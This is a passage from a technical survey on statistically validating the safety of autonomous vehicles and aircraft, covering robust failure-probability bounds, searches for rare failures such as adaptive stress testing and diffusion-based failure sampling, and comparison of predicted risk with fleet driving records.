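The filter clearly helped, but these two tests provide little evidence for the bound. Cherenson and colleagues used a single value of $L$ for every state. They based the racing car's value on 100 recorded laps and did not say how they derived the F-16's. They note that engineers can treat the radius as a tuning parameter when it is unknown. The F-16 crashed in 12 per cent of flights, above the 5 per cent limit, but this does not contradict the theory because the guarantee applies to each decision, not to a whole flight. The researchers also did not verify the backup controllers for either vehicle.

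#### The Lipschitz assumption for learned systems

For a system with a learned perception component, the Lipschitz assumption may fail, or hold only with a constant too large to be useful. Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry at 15 metres per second and needs 21.6 metres to stop. In light spray, the camera recognises the lorry at 40 metres, and the car stops with a margin of 18.4 metres. If the spray increases by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the camera recognises the lorry only at 15 metres, and the margin drops to −6.6 metres. The margin has changed by 25 metres, so $L$ is at least 2,500. For a radius of 0.02, the evaluator would have to count every scenario with a margin below 50 metres as a failure, which includes every encounter of this kind.

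A smaller constant would tighten the bound but could make it false. An evaluator who estimates $L$ from pairs of simulated scenarios finds the steepest change in the sample, but steeper changes may exist outside it. If the sudden drop affects one scenario in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 misses it about nine times in ten. Long runs make $L$ harder to estimate, because small differences can grow from step to step.

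The evaluator can avoid the constant $L$ by estimating the enlarged region directly. For each simulated scenario, a search program looks for a failing scenario within $\rho$ of it. The share of scenarios with a failing neighbour estimates the quantity that appears in the proof before $L$ is introduced. The search requires many more runs, and the estimate is too low if the search misses a failure, but this method does not rely on a smoothness that the network may lack.

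### Sets defined by means and variances

If an evaluator trusts only the mean and variance of a quantity, the ambiguity set contains every distribution with that mean and variance. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the highest possible chance that the quantity is at least $k$ standard deviations above its mean is $1/(1+k^2)$. In the example, the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst-case probability is 4.2 per cent, or 42,000 in a million. The distribution that reaches this probability has only two values, one at the threshold and one slightly below the mean.

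Loureiro and Cunis (2026), in *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, extend this idea to systems that move. They assume that the system's motion is fully predictable and only its starting state is random, with known values for a few moments (averages of the state's components, their squares and so on). They calculate an upper bound on the probability that the system enters an unsafe region within a given time. Their method replaces the search over all starting distributions with a series of optimisation problems that a computer can solve. Each problem gives a tighter bound than the last but takes longer to solve.

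In Loureiro and Cunis's first example, a single quantity starts between −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.05, and drifts away from zero over time. Their bound on its chance of reaching 0.5 within one unit of time is 0.31. When they simulated one smooth starting distribution with the same mean and variance, the chance was only 0.079. However, the mean and variance alone do not justify a lower bound. The quantity reaches 0.5 in time only if it starts at about 0.33 or above, and the Chebyshev formula bounds the chance of that at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.33²), which is also 0.31. A starting distribution with 31 per cent of its probability at 0.33 and the rest at −0.15 reaches this bound.

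Loureiro and Cunis's second example is an uncontrolled object in orbit that may pass near a satellite. If the moments are known exactly, the bound on the chance that the object enters a zone around the satellite is about 0.62. If each moment can vary by a relative amount $\kappa = 0.008$, or 0.8 per cent, on either side of its value, the bound rises to 0.91.

That is a steep rise, but a 0.8 per cent change in the moments is larger than it seems. The moments are the averages of a position, measured from the centre of the Earth, and of its square. The variance is the small difference between the second average and the square of the first. For the object's main position coordinate, in Loureiro and Cunis's scaled units, the averages are 0.9754 and 1.0015, so the variance is 0.050. If the first average falls by 0.8 per cent and the second rises by the same percentage, the variance rises to 0.073,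 an increase of 46 per cent. An evaluator who uses such a set should therefore state the uncertainty in terms of the mean and standard deviation, which are easier to compare with data.

The method has practical limits too. For an unsafe zone far from the object's expected path, the bound was 0.52, and Loureiro and Cunis expect that the true value is considerably smaller. Tightening it would take much more computing, and one bound for the first zone took 51 seconds with only four state variables. The method also needs equations of motion in polynomial form, so Loureiro and Cunis replaced the law of gravity with an approximation, which they acknowledge may compromise the rigour of the bounds. A neural network driving from camera images would be much harder to approximate with a short polynomial than an orbit.

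### Choosing the radius

A bound over an ambiguity set is only as credible as the choice of the set's radius. One can set the radius from data by sorting $n$ independent records into $K$ categories and using a standard result cited in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026). When $n$ is large, $2n$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the recorded shares from the true shares follows a chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. With 32 categories, 95 per cent of that distribution lies below 45, so the radius is $45/(2n)$. About 2,250 records give a radius of 0.01.

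The rule is an approximation for large samples. The same paper gives a second rule that holds for any number of records. Under this rule, the chance that the divergence exceeds $\rho$ is at most $(n+1)^K e^{-n\rho}$. For 2,250 records and 32 categories, this requires a radius of 0.11, which is 11 times the radius from the first rule.

Putting the 0.01 from this calculation straight into the Kullback-Leibler bound is wrong for two reasons. First, the calculation uses the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,r)$. The direction hardly matters for common events, but for a nominal risk of one in a million, a radius of 0.01 in this direction allows a worst-case risk of one in 100. Second, the records constrain only the shares of the 32 categories, not how probability is spread within each category, and a failure region with a probability of one in a million is usually a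 tiny part of one category.

The radius must also grow with the length of the scenario. In the earlier example with sensor noise at each of 100 steps, noise that is 10 per cent wider than assumed gives a divergence of about 0.0097 per step. Because the steps are independent, the divergences add up to 0.97 over the run. In a Kullback-Leibler set large enough to include this modest error, a nominal risk of one in a million can rise to about 9 per cent in the worst case.

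An evaluator can also measure how much distributions have differed in the past, for example between two cities or between summer and winter, and choose a radius that covers those differences. This bases the radius on observed data, but it assumes that the next change will be no larger than the earlier ones. With few past changes to compare, the evaluator cannot attach a confidence level to that assumption.

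### Structured sets

The obvious objection to these bounds is that they are too loose to use. A worst case of 1,570 or 42,000 failures per million scenarios doesn't help a regulator determine whether a car fails once or ten times per million. A better calculation would not tighten the bounds, because the chi-square and Kullback-Leibler values are exact for their sets. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* reports the related result that, among estimates of an expected cost whose chance of being too low shrinks exponentially with more data, the worst case over a Kullback-Leibler set is the least conservative.

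The usual reply is to add structure to the set so that it allows only changes that could plausibly occur. Suppose the car in the example fails only in the category of wet roads with short gaps, which makes up 1 per cent of scenarios, and fails in one in 10,000 of those. The overall risk is again one in a million. If only the shares of the 32 categories are uncertain, a radius of 0.01 lets the dangerous category's share rise from 1 to 2.7 per cent, or to 3.1 per cent if the divergence is taken in the direction that matches the data. The worst case is then about 3 in a million, compared with 1,570 in a million for the unstructured set.

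The radius can be smaller still, because the evaluator needs to bound only the failure probability, not all 32 shares at once. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* explains that a smaller set can give the required confidence even if it probably does not contain the true distribution. For large samples, the evaluator can use the chi-square value for one degree of freedom instead of the one for 31. With 2,250 records and one-sided 95 per cent confidence, the radius falls from 0.01 to 0.0006, the share of the dangerous category rises only to 1.4 per cent, and the worst-case failure probability is 1.4 in a million.

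With this added structure, the bound no longer covers changes inside a category. If the short gaps on wet roads became shorter on average, the failure rate of one in 10,000 would no longer hold, and the bound would not account for the increase. The structure assumes that the distribution within each category stays the same, and the evaluator needs evidence for that assumption as much as for the nominal distribution.

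A simple way to define the set is to cap the likelihood ratio, so that no scenario is more than, for example, three times as common as assumed. The worst-case risk is then 3 in a million. But *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) calls such a cap untenable in many cases, because it implies that the real tail falls at least as fast as the assumed one. Shifting the normal distribution by even 0.14 standard deviations breaks every cap, because the ratio of the shifted density to the original grows without limit in the tail.

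Info-gap analysis also relies on structure, but it turns the question round. The evaluator fixes the highest acceptable failure probability and calculates how large an error in the distribution the system can tolerate before exceeding it. Ben-Haim and Cogan, in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, work through a system that fails when a random property lies more than three standard deviations above its mean, an estimated probability of 0.00135. The tolerable error, which they call the robustness, is

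$$\hat h = \frac{P_c}{P} - 1 \qquad \text{for } P \le P_c \le 2P$$

where $P_c$ is the acceptable probability and $P$ the estimate. For an acceptable probability of 0.002, the robustness is 0.48. If the acceptable probability equals the estimate, the robustness is zero, so meeting a requirement exactly leaves no room for error.

When the limit exceeds $2P$, the robustness jumps to infinity, because the model's constraints do not allow any distribution to give more than twice the estimated failure probability. In the one-in-a-million example, a system would be infinitely robust against a limit of 3 in a million. This result comes from the chosen constraints, not from evidence about the world, and the two fits to the German motorway cut-ins differed by far more than a factor of two.

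### Failure-free tests and changing profiles

A different kind of bound starts from test results and needs no nominal failure probability. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, consider systems such as nuclear reactor protection, where engineers run thousands of tests and expect no failures. The situations the system must handle, called demands, fall into classes. Class $i$ gets $n_i$ tests and makes up a share $\pi_i$ of demands in operation.

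Suppose that class $i$ fails with an unknown probability $f_i$. The chance of passing every test is at most $e^{-\sum_i n_i f_i}$. For a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, Bishop and Povyakalo keep only the failure rates for which this chance is at least $\alpha$, which means that $\sum_i n_i f_i$ is at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$. The risk in operation, $\sum_i \pi_i f_i$, is then largest if all the failures are in the class with the fewest tests for its share of use:

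$$P_{\text{fail}} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\max_i \frac{\pi_i}{n_i}$$

In their example, 3,000 tests in five classes produce no failures. If the classes occur in the same proportions in use as in the tests, the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. One class received only 6 tests because it was expected to make up 0.2 per cent of demands. If its share in use is 10 percentage points higher, the bound rises to about 40 in 1,000.

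Just 300 extra tests in that class reduce the worst case across all changes of up to 10 points in a class's share of the operational profile to a little over 2 in 1,000. Another class then becomes the weakest. With 300 extra tests in every class, the original bound of 1 in 1,000 holds for all such changes.

The number of tests needed grows quickly for rarer failures. To claim at most one failure in a million under any mix of classes, the evaluator needs about 3 million failure-free tests in every class, or 96 million for 32 classes. Simulation can sometimes provide that many. Even then, the bound holds only if the tests within each class represent the demands of that class in use. If an evaluator sorts scenarios by weather and road type, for example, the bound may not hold once the vehicles on the road within one of those classes begin to look different.

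## Searching for failures the distribution makes rare or leaves out

Reweighting and most of the bounds above start from a simulated failure probability, so if the simulation missed a way of failing, they will be wrong too. To find missed failures, an evaluator can use a search program that steers each simulation towards danger instead of drawing scenarios at random. Most such programs still use the scenario distribution to rank failures, decide where to look, or estimate risk from the failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that the search is difficult because failures are rare and a system may have several failure modes, meaning separate clusters of similar failures.

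### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely failure, because other drivers can always cause some crash. Their method lets a learning program choose the disturbances. At each time step, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes, the following happens:

1. The program picks a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a measurement error, which the simulator would otherwise have drawn at random.
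2. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the system under test respond.
3. The simulator returns the probability of $x_t$ under the disturbance model and indicates whether the system has failed.
4. The program receives a reward, from which it learns to choose better disturbances in later runs.

The usual reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the system fails} \\ -c & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \ln d(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

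where $R_E$ is generally zero, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), and the penalty $c$ often grows with the distance by which the run missed a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the run with the highest total is the most probable one that ends in failure.

The penalty $c$ has to be large, or the program will miss failures that the disturbance model makes very rare. Suppose a safe run with ordinary disturbances collects −2 and $c$ is 20, for a total of −22. A failing run with a probability below $e^{-22}$, or about 3 in 10 billion, then scores worse than the safe run, and the program learns to avoid it.

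Some simulators do not expose their internal state. For these, Lee and colleagues let the program choose the seeds of the random number generator, and the simulator turns each seed into a disturbance drawn from its own model. The method is easy to attach to existing software, but it can only find disturbances that the model produces in a reasonable number of draws. If a strong gust has a probability of one in a million per step, trying 10,000 seeds at that step has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

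An error in the disturbance model can also change which failure appears most likely. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, had no driving data for their simulated junction, so they chose the probabilities by hand. In each 0.18-second step, another car accelerates by an extra 1.5 metres per second squared with probability 0.01, or by an extra 3 with probability 0.001, regardless of what it did in the previous step.

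Suppose the system under test crashes if the other car gains 1.6 metres per second. Six moderate accelerations in a row are enough to cause this, and if the model draws each one independently, their probability is $0.01^6$, or one in a trillion. Three hard accelerations are also enough, with a probability of $0.001^3$, or one in a billion. A search with this model would rank the hard sequence as 1,000 times more likely. But real drivers who start to accelerate usually continue for a second or more. If each acceleration continues into the next step with probability 0.9, the moderate sequence has a probability of about 0.6 per cent and the hard one about 0.08 per cent, making the moderate sequence more likely. Both crashes would reveal real weaknesses in the car, but engineers using the first model would focus on the less common one.

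Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and told its developers about the near collisions they found. They also ran a differential version, which searches for encounters in which ACAS X fails and the older TCAS does not. This version excludes collisions that neither system could avoid, but it still uses the disturbance model to rank the rest.

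### Cross-entropy search

Adaptive stress testing returns single failures, while the cross-entropy method builds a proposal distribution for importance sampling:

1. Draw a few thousand scenarios from the current proposal, starting with the assumed distribution $p(x)$ or something close to it.
2. Run them and keep the most dangerous, for example the worst 1 per cent.
3. Weight each of these by its likelihood ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ and fit a new proposal to the weighted set.
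4. Repeat until failures are common, then draw a fresh sample from the final proposal to estimate the failure probability.

The assumed distribution $p(x)$ affects both step 3 and the final estimate. If $p(x)$ gives one type of failure far too little probability, those failures get small weights in step 3, which shift the proposal away from them, and the final sample may contain none.

The proposal can miss a failure mode even if $p(x)$ is correct, as with the isolated long-gap crashes earlier. The following example adapts a simple test problem with two modes from *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024). A car measures the position of the vehicle ahead with two independent, normally distributed errors, one in distance and one sideways. It crashes if it places the vehicle at least three standard deviations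 too far away and also at least three too far to the left or right. The left and right failures each have a probability of 0.00135 × 0.00135, or 1.82 in a million, so the true failure probability is 3.64 in a million.

Suppose the search finds the right-hand mode first and settles on a proposal that shifts both errors by three standard deviations towards it.

| Proposal, 10,000 runs | Crashes | Average estimate, per million | Typical 95% interval |
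|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand mode only | 2,500 | 1.82 | 1.67 to 1.97 |
| Half the runs aimed at each mode | 2,500 | 3.64 | 3.34 to 3.95 |

The estimate from the first proposal is half the true risk. The error can't be detected from the number of crashes or from the relative width of the interval, which is about 8 per cent on either side in both cases. The first proposal can in theory produce a left-hand crash, but the chance of seeing at least one in 10,000 runs is about 1 in 200,000.

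In two dimensions, the evaluator can find the second mode with a thousand runs. If they were spread evenly over errors of up to six standard deviations, about 60 would land in each failing corner. With a disturbance at each of 100 time steps, evenly spread runs would almost never produce the coordinated errors that cause a crash, so the evaluator has to search repeatedly from different starting points or use more flexible proposals.

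### The highway study

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues carried out one of the first large applications of cross-entropy search to a complete driving system. They simulated about 2 kilometres of the I-80 motorway in California, with five other vehicles around the car under test. Their base distribution gave the vehicles starting speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second and random positions and headings within narrow ranges. A neural network trained on traffic video drove the other vehicles, and randomly varying 404 of its weights from run to run produced a range of driving styles.

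A run counted as dangerous if the shortest time to collision fell below a threshold. The table gives the number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors. For the lidar system, plain Monte Carlo used 1.3 million runs and the cross-entropy estimate used 100,000. For the system that also had a camera, each method used 50,000 runs.

| System | Threshold | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy |
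|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.14 s | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 9 |
| Lidar | 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 |
| Lidar | 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| Lidar | 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.22 s | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.23 s | 206 ± 62 | 130 ± 29 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.24 s | 432 ± 90 | 190 ± 31 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.25 s | 675 ± 113 | 452 ± 135 |

The cross-entropy estimate is lower in seven of the eight rows, and the two largest gaps are about 2.5 standard errors. The rows for each system share the same runs, so chance could explain this pattern, but so could a proposal that undersamples some failures. O'Kelly and colleagues used a single-peaked distribution for each position and speed, and the learned proposal concentrated on vehicles that boxed the car in while those behind it drove 20 per cent faster. To keep the other drivers realistic and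 the importance weights numerically stable, they also let the proposal shift the average of each network weight by at most 0.01. This limit was sensible, but it kept the search from concentrating on drivers very unlike those in the video.

The speed-up is also smaller than it looks because the comparison leaves out the runs used to train the proposal, which numbered 500,000 for the lidar system. Plain Monte Carlo with 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4 or 5 per million at the lowest threshold, about half that of the cross-entropy estimate. For the camera system, training took only 20,000 runs, and the method still outperformed plain Monte Carlo with those runs counted.

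The results also depend on how danger is defined. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car and stopped each run at impact. The bumper is 2.4 metres ahead of the centre, so in a frontal crash at 10 metres per second the measured time never falls below 0.24 seconds. The runs that fall below the lowest thresholds are therefore mostly sideswipes and very fast crashes.

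### The OpenPilot study

A year later, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, evaluated OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI, a company they had no connection with. They replaced the cross-entropy search with adaptive multilevel splitting, which doesn't need a formula for the proposal distribution. It starts with random scenarios from the base distribution, discards the safest ones, replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones, and changes the copies in small random steps that follow the base distribution. Repeating this moves the whole set towards failure. The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares kept in each round, so ten rounds that each keep 40 per cent would give $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000.

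The test ran the same kind of learned drivers as the highway study on a one-kilometre stretch of road in the CARLA driving simulator, with five other vehicles and runs of up to 10 seconds. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of 10 compared with plain Monte Carlo. Norden and colleagues then trained a normalizing flow on the failures and used it as a proposal distribution, which reduced the variance by a factor of about 100, this time counting the training runs.

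Norden and colleagues estimated that OpenPilot failed once in 10,000 simulated runs. At about 20 metres per second, those runs cover 2,000 kilometres, or 1,250 miles. Customers had by then driven more than 10 million miles with OpenPilot, which at that rate would have produced more than 8,000 failures, yet the researchers knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Human drivers presumably prevented many crashes, and most equipped cars also had a radar, which the simulator could not model. The estimate therefore applies to the 2019 software without a driver or radar.

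The result also depends on the weather assumed in the base distribution, for which Norden and colleagues cite no records. The distribution's formulas imply that it rains in 42 per cent of drives, always heavily, and that no drives take place at night. The failures formed four clusters, which combined rain or direct sunlight with high or low relative speed. In the sunlight cases, the camera's output correctly showed high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software made poor use of this information and the vehicle accelerated into that car.

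Engineers can act on that finding whatever the weather statistics are, but whether they should prioritise rain over sunlight depends on those statistics. Suppose two thirds of the simulated crashes happened in rain. If rain actually fell in 10 per cent of drives, the total crash rate would drop by about a third, and dry crashes would be more than three times as common as wet ones. Norden and colleagues say that no search algorithm can correct an unrealistic simulator or model of human behaviour.

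Later methods mainly changed the search. They use more flexible proposals that can represent several failure modes and long sequences of disturbances, or they require fewer runs of a computationally demanding simulator.

### Bayesian safety validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, took the second route. They fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts from past runs where the system will fail and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round adds three new runs:

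- one where the surrogate is most uncertain, to explore;
- one on the predicted boundary of the failing region, to locate it more precisely;
- one inside the predicted failing region, drawn in proportion to the assumed probability $p(x)$.

The assumed probability $p(x)$ also influences the first two choices, but less with each round, so the search gradually spreads into regions that are unlikely under $p(x)$. At the end, the evaluator adds up $p(x)$ over the region where the surrogate predicts failure.

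Moss and colleagues tested the contribution of each rule on a problem with two separate failing regions, using 90 runs per trial.

| Rules used | Runs that failed | Relative error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Failing region only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

The two methods that found the most failures gave the worst estimates, since a search can find many failures by returning to the same place. A high failure count therefore does not show that a search was thorough.

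Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images. They described each landing approach by its angle and the distance to the runway. In 999 runs, the method found 571 failures and estimated a failure probability of 0.58 per cent. Plain Monte Carlo would have found about six failures in the same number of runs.

The assumed angle was normally distributed around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If the detector failed whenever the angle was more than 1.4 degrees from the mean, this model would give a failure probability of 0.5 per cent, but a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees would give 2 per cent. The estimate converged after about 400 runs, but this does not show that the assumed standard deviation is right. Moss and colleagues say that the result depends largely on the assumed model and recommend fitting it to flight data.

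The surrogate maps the failing region, so the evaluator can recompute the risk for a new distribution without rerunning the detector. The map is less reliable where the old distribution placed few runs, and it can miss a small isolated failure between two tested points. It also covers only angle and distance. Moss and colleagues suggest adding weather, time of day and other airports, each of which would make the map harder to fill in.

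### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues train a diffusion model to generate whole sequences of disturbances that make the system fail:

1. Draw sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them and record the safety margin of each run.
2. Train the diffusion model to produce sequences for a requested margin.
3. Request margins between the current level and failure, and simulate the results.
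4. Lower the level to the worst 30 to 50 per cent of these runs, retrain on all runs below it, and repeat until the level reaches failure.

They compared this with a two-peaked cross-entropy proposal and adaptive stress testing, giving each method the same number of simulations. To measure coverage, they collected 1,000 failures by plain Monte Carlo and calculated the share with at least one generated failure nearby.

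| Simulated system | Method | Generated runs that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | – |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Diffusion | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |

Adaptive stress testing searches for the single most likely failure, so its low coverage is unsurprising. The diffusion model represents the variety of failures better. But coverage is measured against failures that the assumed disturbance model produced, so a score of 98 per cent gives no information about failures that the disturbance model leaves out. Measuring coverage also takes a lot of computation. The lander fails about once in 1.8 million runs, and collecting its failures took 2 billion runs, or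 520 days on one processor core. This would be impractical for a system that fails once in a billion runs.

The lander's failures formed two groups, which corresponded to roughly constant errors in its measured position and orientation. This pattern follows from the assumption of independent, normally distributed noise, which makes many small errors more likely than one large error with the same total. Relative to a sequence with no errors, 100 errors of half a standard deviation in the same direction have a density of $e^{-12.5}$, or about 4 in a million, while a single error of 50 standard deviations has a density of $e^{-1250}$. But a badly calibrated sensor produces a constant error all the time, so the search found a realistic failure to which the disturbance model had given far too small a probability.

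In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) applied the method to a car crossing a junction while another vehicle arrives from one of four directions. For comparison, about 800 million plain runs over three weeks produced 5,020 crashes. Their first diffusion model covered all four directions, but crashes with vehicles from the north dominated its training data, and it missed failure modes from the other directions. They then trained a separate model for each direction and distilled each one into a model that generates a sequence in one step instead of 1,000.

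| Other vehicle comes from | Crashes in plain simulation | Generated runs that crash | Coverage | Coverage after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,892 | 0.5% | 90% | 20% |
| South | 1,028 | 21% | 80% | 74% |
| East | 1,017 | 1.6% | 78% | 58% |
| West | 1,083 | 0.9% | 43% | 31% |

In the north, the distilled model's runs crashed nearly five times as often as the original's but covered less than a quarter as many of the known failures. The crash rate in the paper is uncertain. The 5,020 crashes amount to about 6 per million runs, but in a later test of 130,000 runs the same ordinary controller crashed 223 times per million. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

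Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, start from a diffusion model that generates the inputs and the system's response together. They then apply exponential tilting, which Rowe and colleagues used to make traffic agents more aggressive. Here the weight is $e^{\beta S}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength and $S$ is a learned score that should be higher for failures. The failure probability in the tilted distribution is

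$$P_\beta(F) = P(F)\,\frac{E[e^{\beta S}\mid F]}{E[e^{\beta S}]}$$

Tilting therefore helps on average only if failures score higher than other scenarios. Suppose $\beta S$ is 5 for a known failure mode, −1 for an unknown one and about 0 for safe scenarios. If failures are rare, tilting makes the known mode about 150 times more common and the unknown one nearly three times rarer.

Khandait and colleagues point out that the diffusion model does not have to represent the system accurately, because the score comes from actual simulations. This is right for finding failures, but estimating risk still requires each failure's probability in real operation.

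### When a search finds a nearly impossible failure

Suppose a search finds that a car crashes when another vehicle cuts in and brakes hard within the same second. The scenario generator draws cutting in and braking independently and assigns this combination a probability of one in a billion per cut-in. The evaluator should not discard the failure as too rare, because that probability may be wrong.

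1. Check that the failure is physically possible. Compare the accelerations with what tyres can deliver and the sensor errors with what the sensor can produce, and look for simulator faults such as overlapping vehicles. If possible, reproduce the crash in a second simulator or on a test track. A run that breaks the laws of physics points to a bug in the simulator, and the evaluator should fix the bug and repeat the search.
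2. Define the type of scenario broadly enough to count it. Any one exact sequence of events has a tiny probability, so the evaluator should count all cut-ins followed by hard braking within a second, for example, and simulate many variants to find out how often the car crashes in them. Assume that it crashes in 5 per cent.
3. Look for the type in recordings, including crash reports and data from other places. If 4 of 200,000 recorded cut-ins match, the frequency is about 20 in a million, or 20,000 times the assumed one. If none match, the upper limit with 95 per cent confidence is still 15 in a million, which is no support for one in a billion.
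4. Revise the distribution and recompute the risk. Four matches imply about 1 crash per million cut-ins from this type alone. The generator also needs a link between cutting in and braking, since the same fault could make other dangerous combinations too rare.
5. If the new risk is too high, or the data cannot rule out that it is, change the system or exclude those conditions from its operational design domain. When a fix is cheap, it may be quicker to make it than to collect enough data to show that it is unnecessary.

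After a fix, the evaluator has to run the search again from the beginning, because the old proposal still concentrates on the failures that the fix removed. In the two-mode example, if engineers eliminate the right-hand crashes, sampling from the one-sided proposal will almost certainly produce no crashes, even though left-hand crashes still occur 1.82 times in a million.

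## Comparing predicted risk with real operation

Fixing a failure and repeating the search improves the system, but the risk estimate still comes from a simulator. Once the system is in service, the evaluator can compare the predicted failure rate with the failures that occur. If failures are rare, the system must travel a very long distance to make this comparison possible. The comparison is also fair only if the system encounters the mix of conditions that the prediction assumed.

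### How far a system has to drive

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre. The chance of driving $D$ kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda D}$. If this chance is 5 per cent or less, a failure-free record rules out the rate $\lambda$ with 95 per cent confidence. The distance needed is

$$D = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 kilometres therefore takes 300,000 failure-free kilometres, and ruling out a rate above 1 in a million takes 3 million. The same $3/n$ rule bounds the frequency of events missing from a set of recordings.

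Any failure along the way increases the distance.

| Failures observed | Distance needed to rule out a rate above 1 in a million km |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million km |
| 1 | 4.7 million km |
| 2 | 6.3 million km |
| 5 | 10.5 million km |

A system that is safer than the claim requires can easily miss the target of 3 million kilometres without a failure. One that fails on average once in 2 million kilometres is twice as safe as required, but has only a 22 per cent chance of meeting the target. A system ten times as safe as required has a 74 per cent chance.

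Kalra and Paddock made this kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), and their results turned many engineers towards scenario-based testing. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, summarises their finding that it takes more than tens of millions of miles to show that a car is about as safe as a human driver. To show this for fatal crashes, at the 2013 American rate of one per 99 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 297 million miles without one. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take about 96 fatal crashes, or 9.5 billion miles.

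Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, so a large fleet can now drive the shorter of these distances. But the formula assumes a constant rate, and Waymo was developing its software and expanding into new areas while its cars drove those miles.

### Checking a prediction against a count

An evaluator can test a simulated failure rate against the fleet's driving record. Suppose the simulation predicts 2 failures per million kilometres and the fleet has driven 4 million, so the evaluator expects 8 failures. If 15 occur, the prediction is probably too low, because a true rate of 2 per million would produce 15 or more only 1.7 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the real rate runs from 2.1 to 6.2 per million.

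After 400,000 kilometres, the evaluator would expect 0.8 failures. Two or more would occur 19 per cent of the time even if the prediction were right, so an early record cannot confirm the prediction and can refute it only if the error is very large. Near misses are more frequent and provide evidence sooner, but a simulator can match their rate and still be wrong about crashes.

Risk is exposure times failure probability, and the total number of failures does not show which of the two was mispredicted, so the evaluator should check them separately. If the fleet met cut-ins twice as often as the generator assumed but handled them as well as predicted, the exposure estimate was wrong, and a few thousand kilometres of logs would have been enough to show it.

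The prediction and the operating record must also describe the same system, but OpenPilot's simulated failure rate and its customers' mileage described different ones.

### Running the same scenarios in simulation and on the road

Evaluators can learn more from a small number of real tests by using them to correct a large simulation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a criterion for whether a simulator is good enough for this. The simulator passes if the simulated and real estimates of the failure probability differ by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, with a stated confidence.

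This example uses invented numbers and counts near misses as failures. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points is 83 per cent, so the simulator fails to meet the required 95 per cent. Doubling the simulated runs raises the confidence to only 91 per cent. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and just passes.

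The evaluator then runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator, finds a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent, and widens the confidence interval by the tolerance on each side. This gives an interval of 0.7 to 5.0 per cent for the real rate, with at least 90 per cent confidence. But the 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower 90 per cent interval of 2.1 to 4.7 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller tolerance, but more simulation alone would not allow this, because the road sample has a standard error of 0.81 points and no simulator could pass with a tolerance much below 1.6 points.

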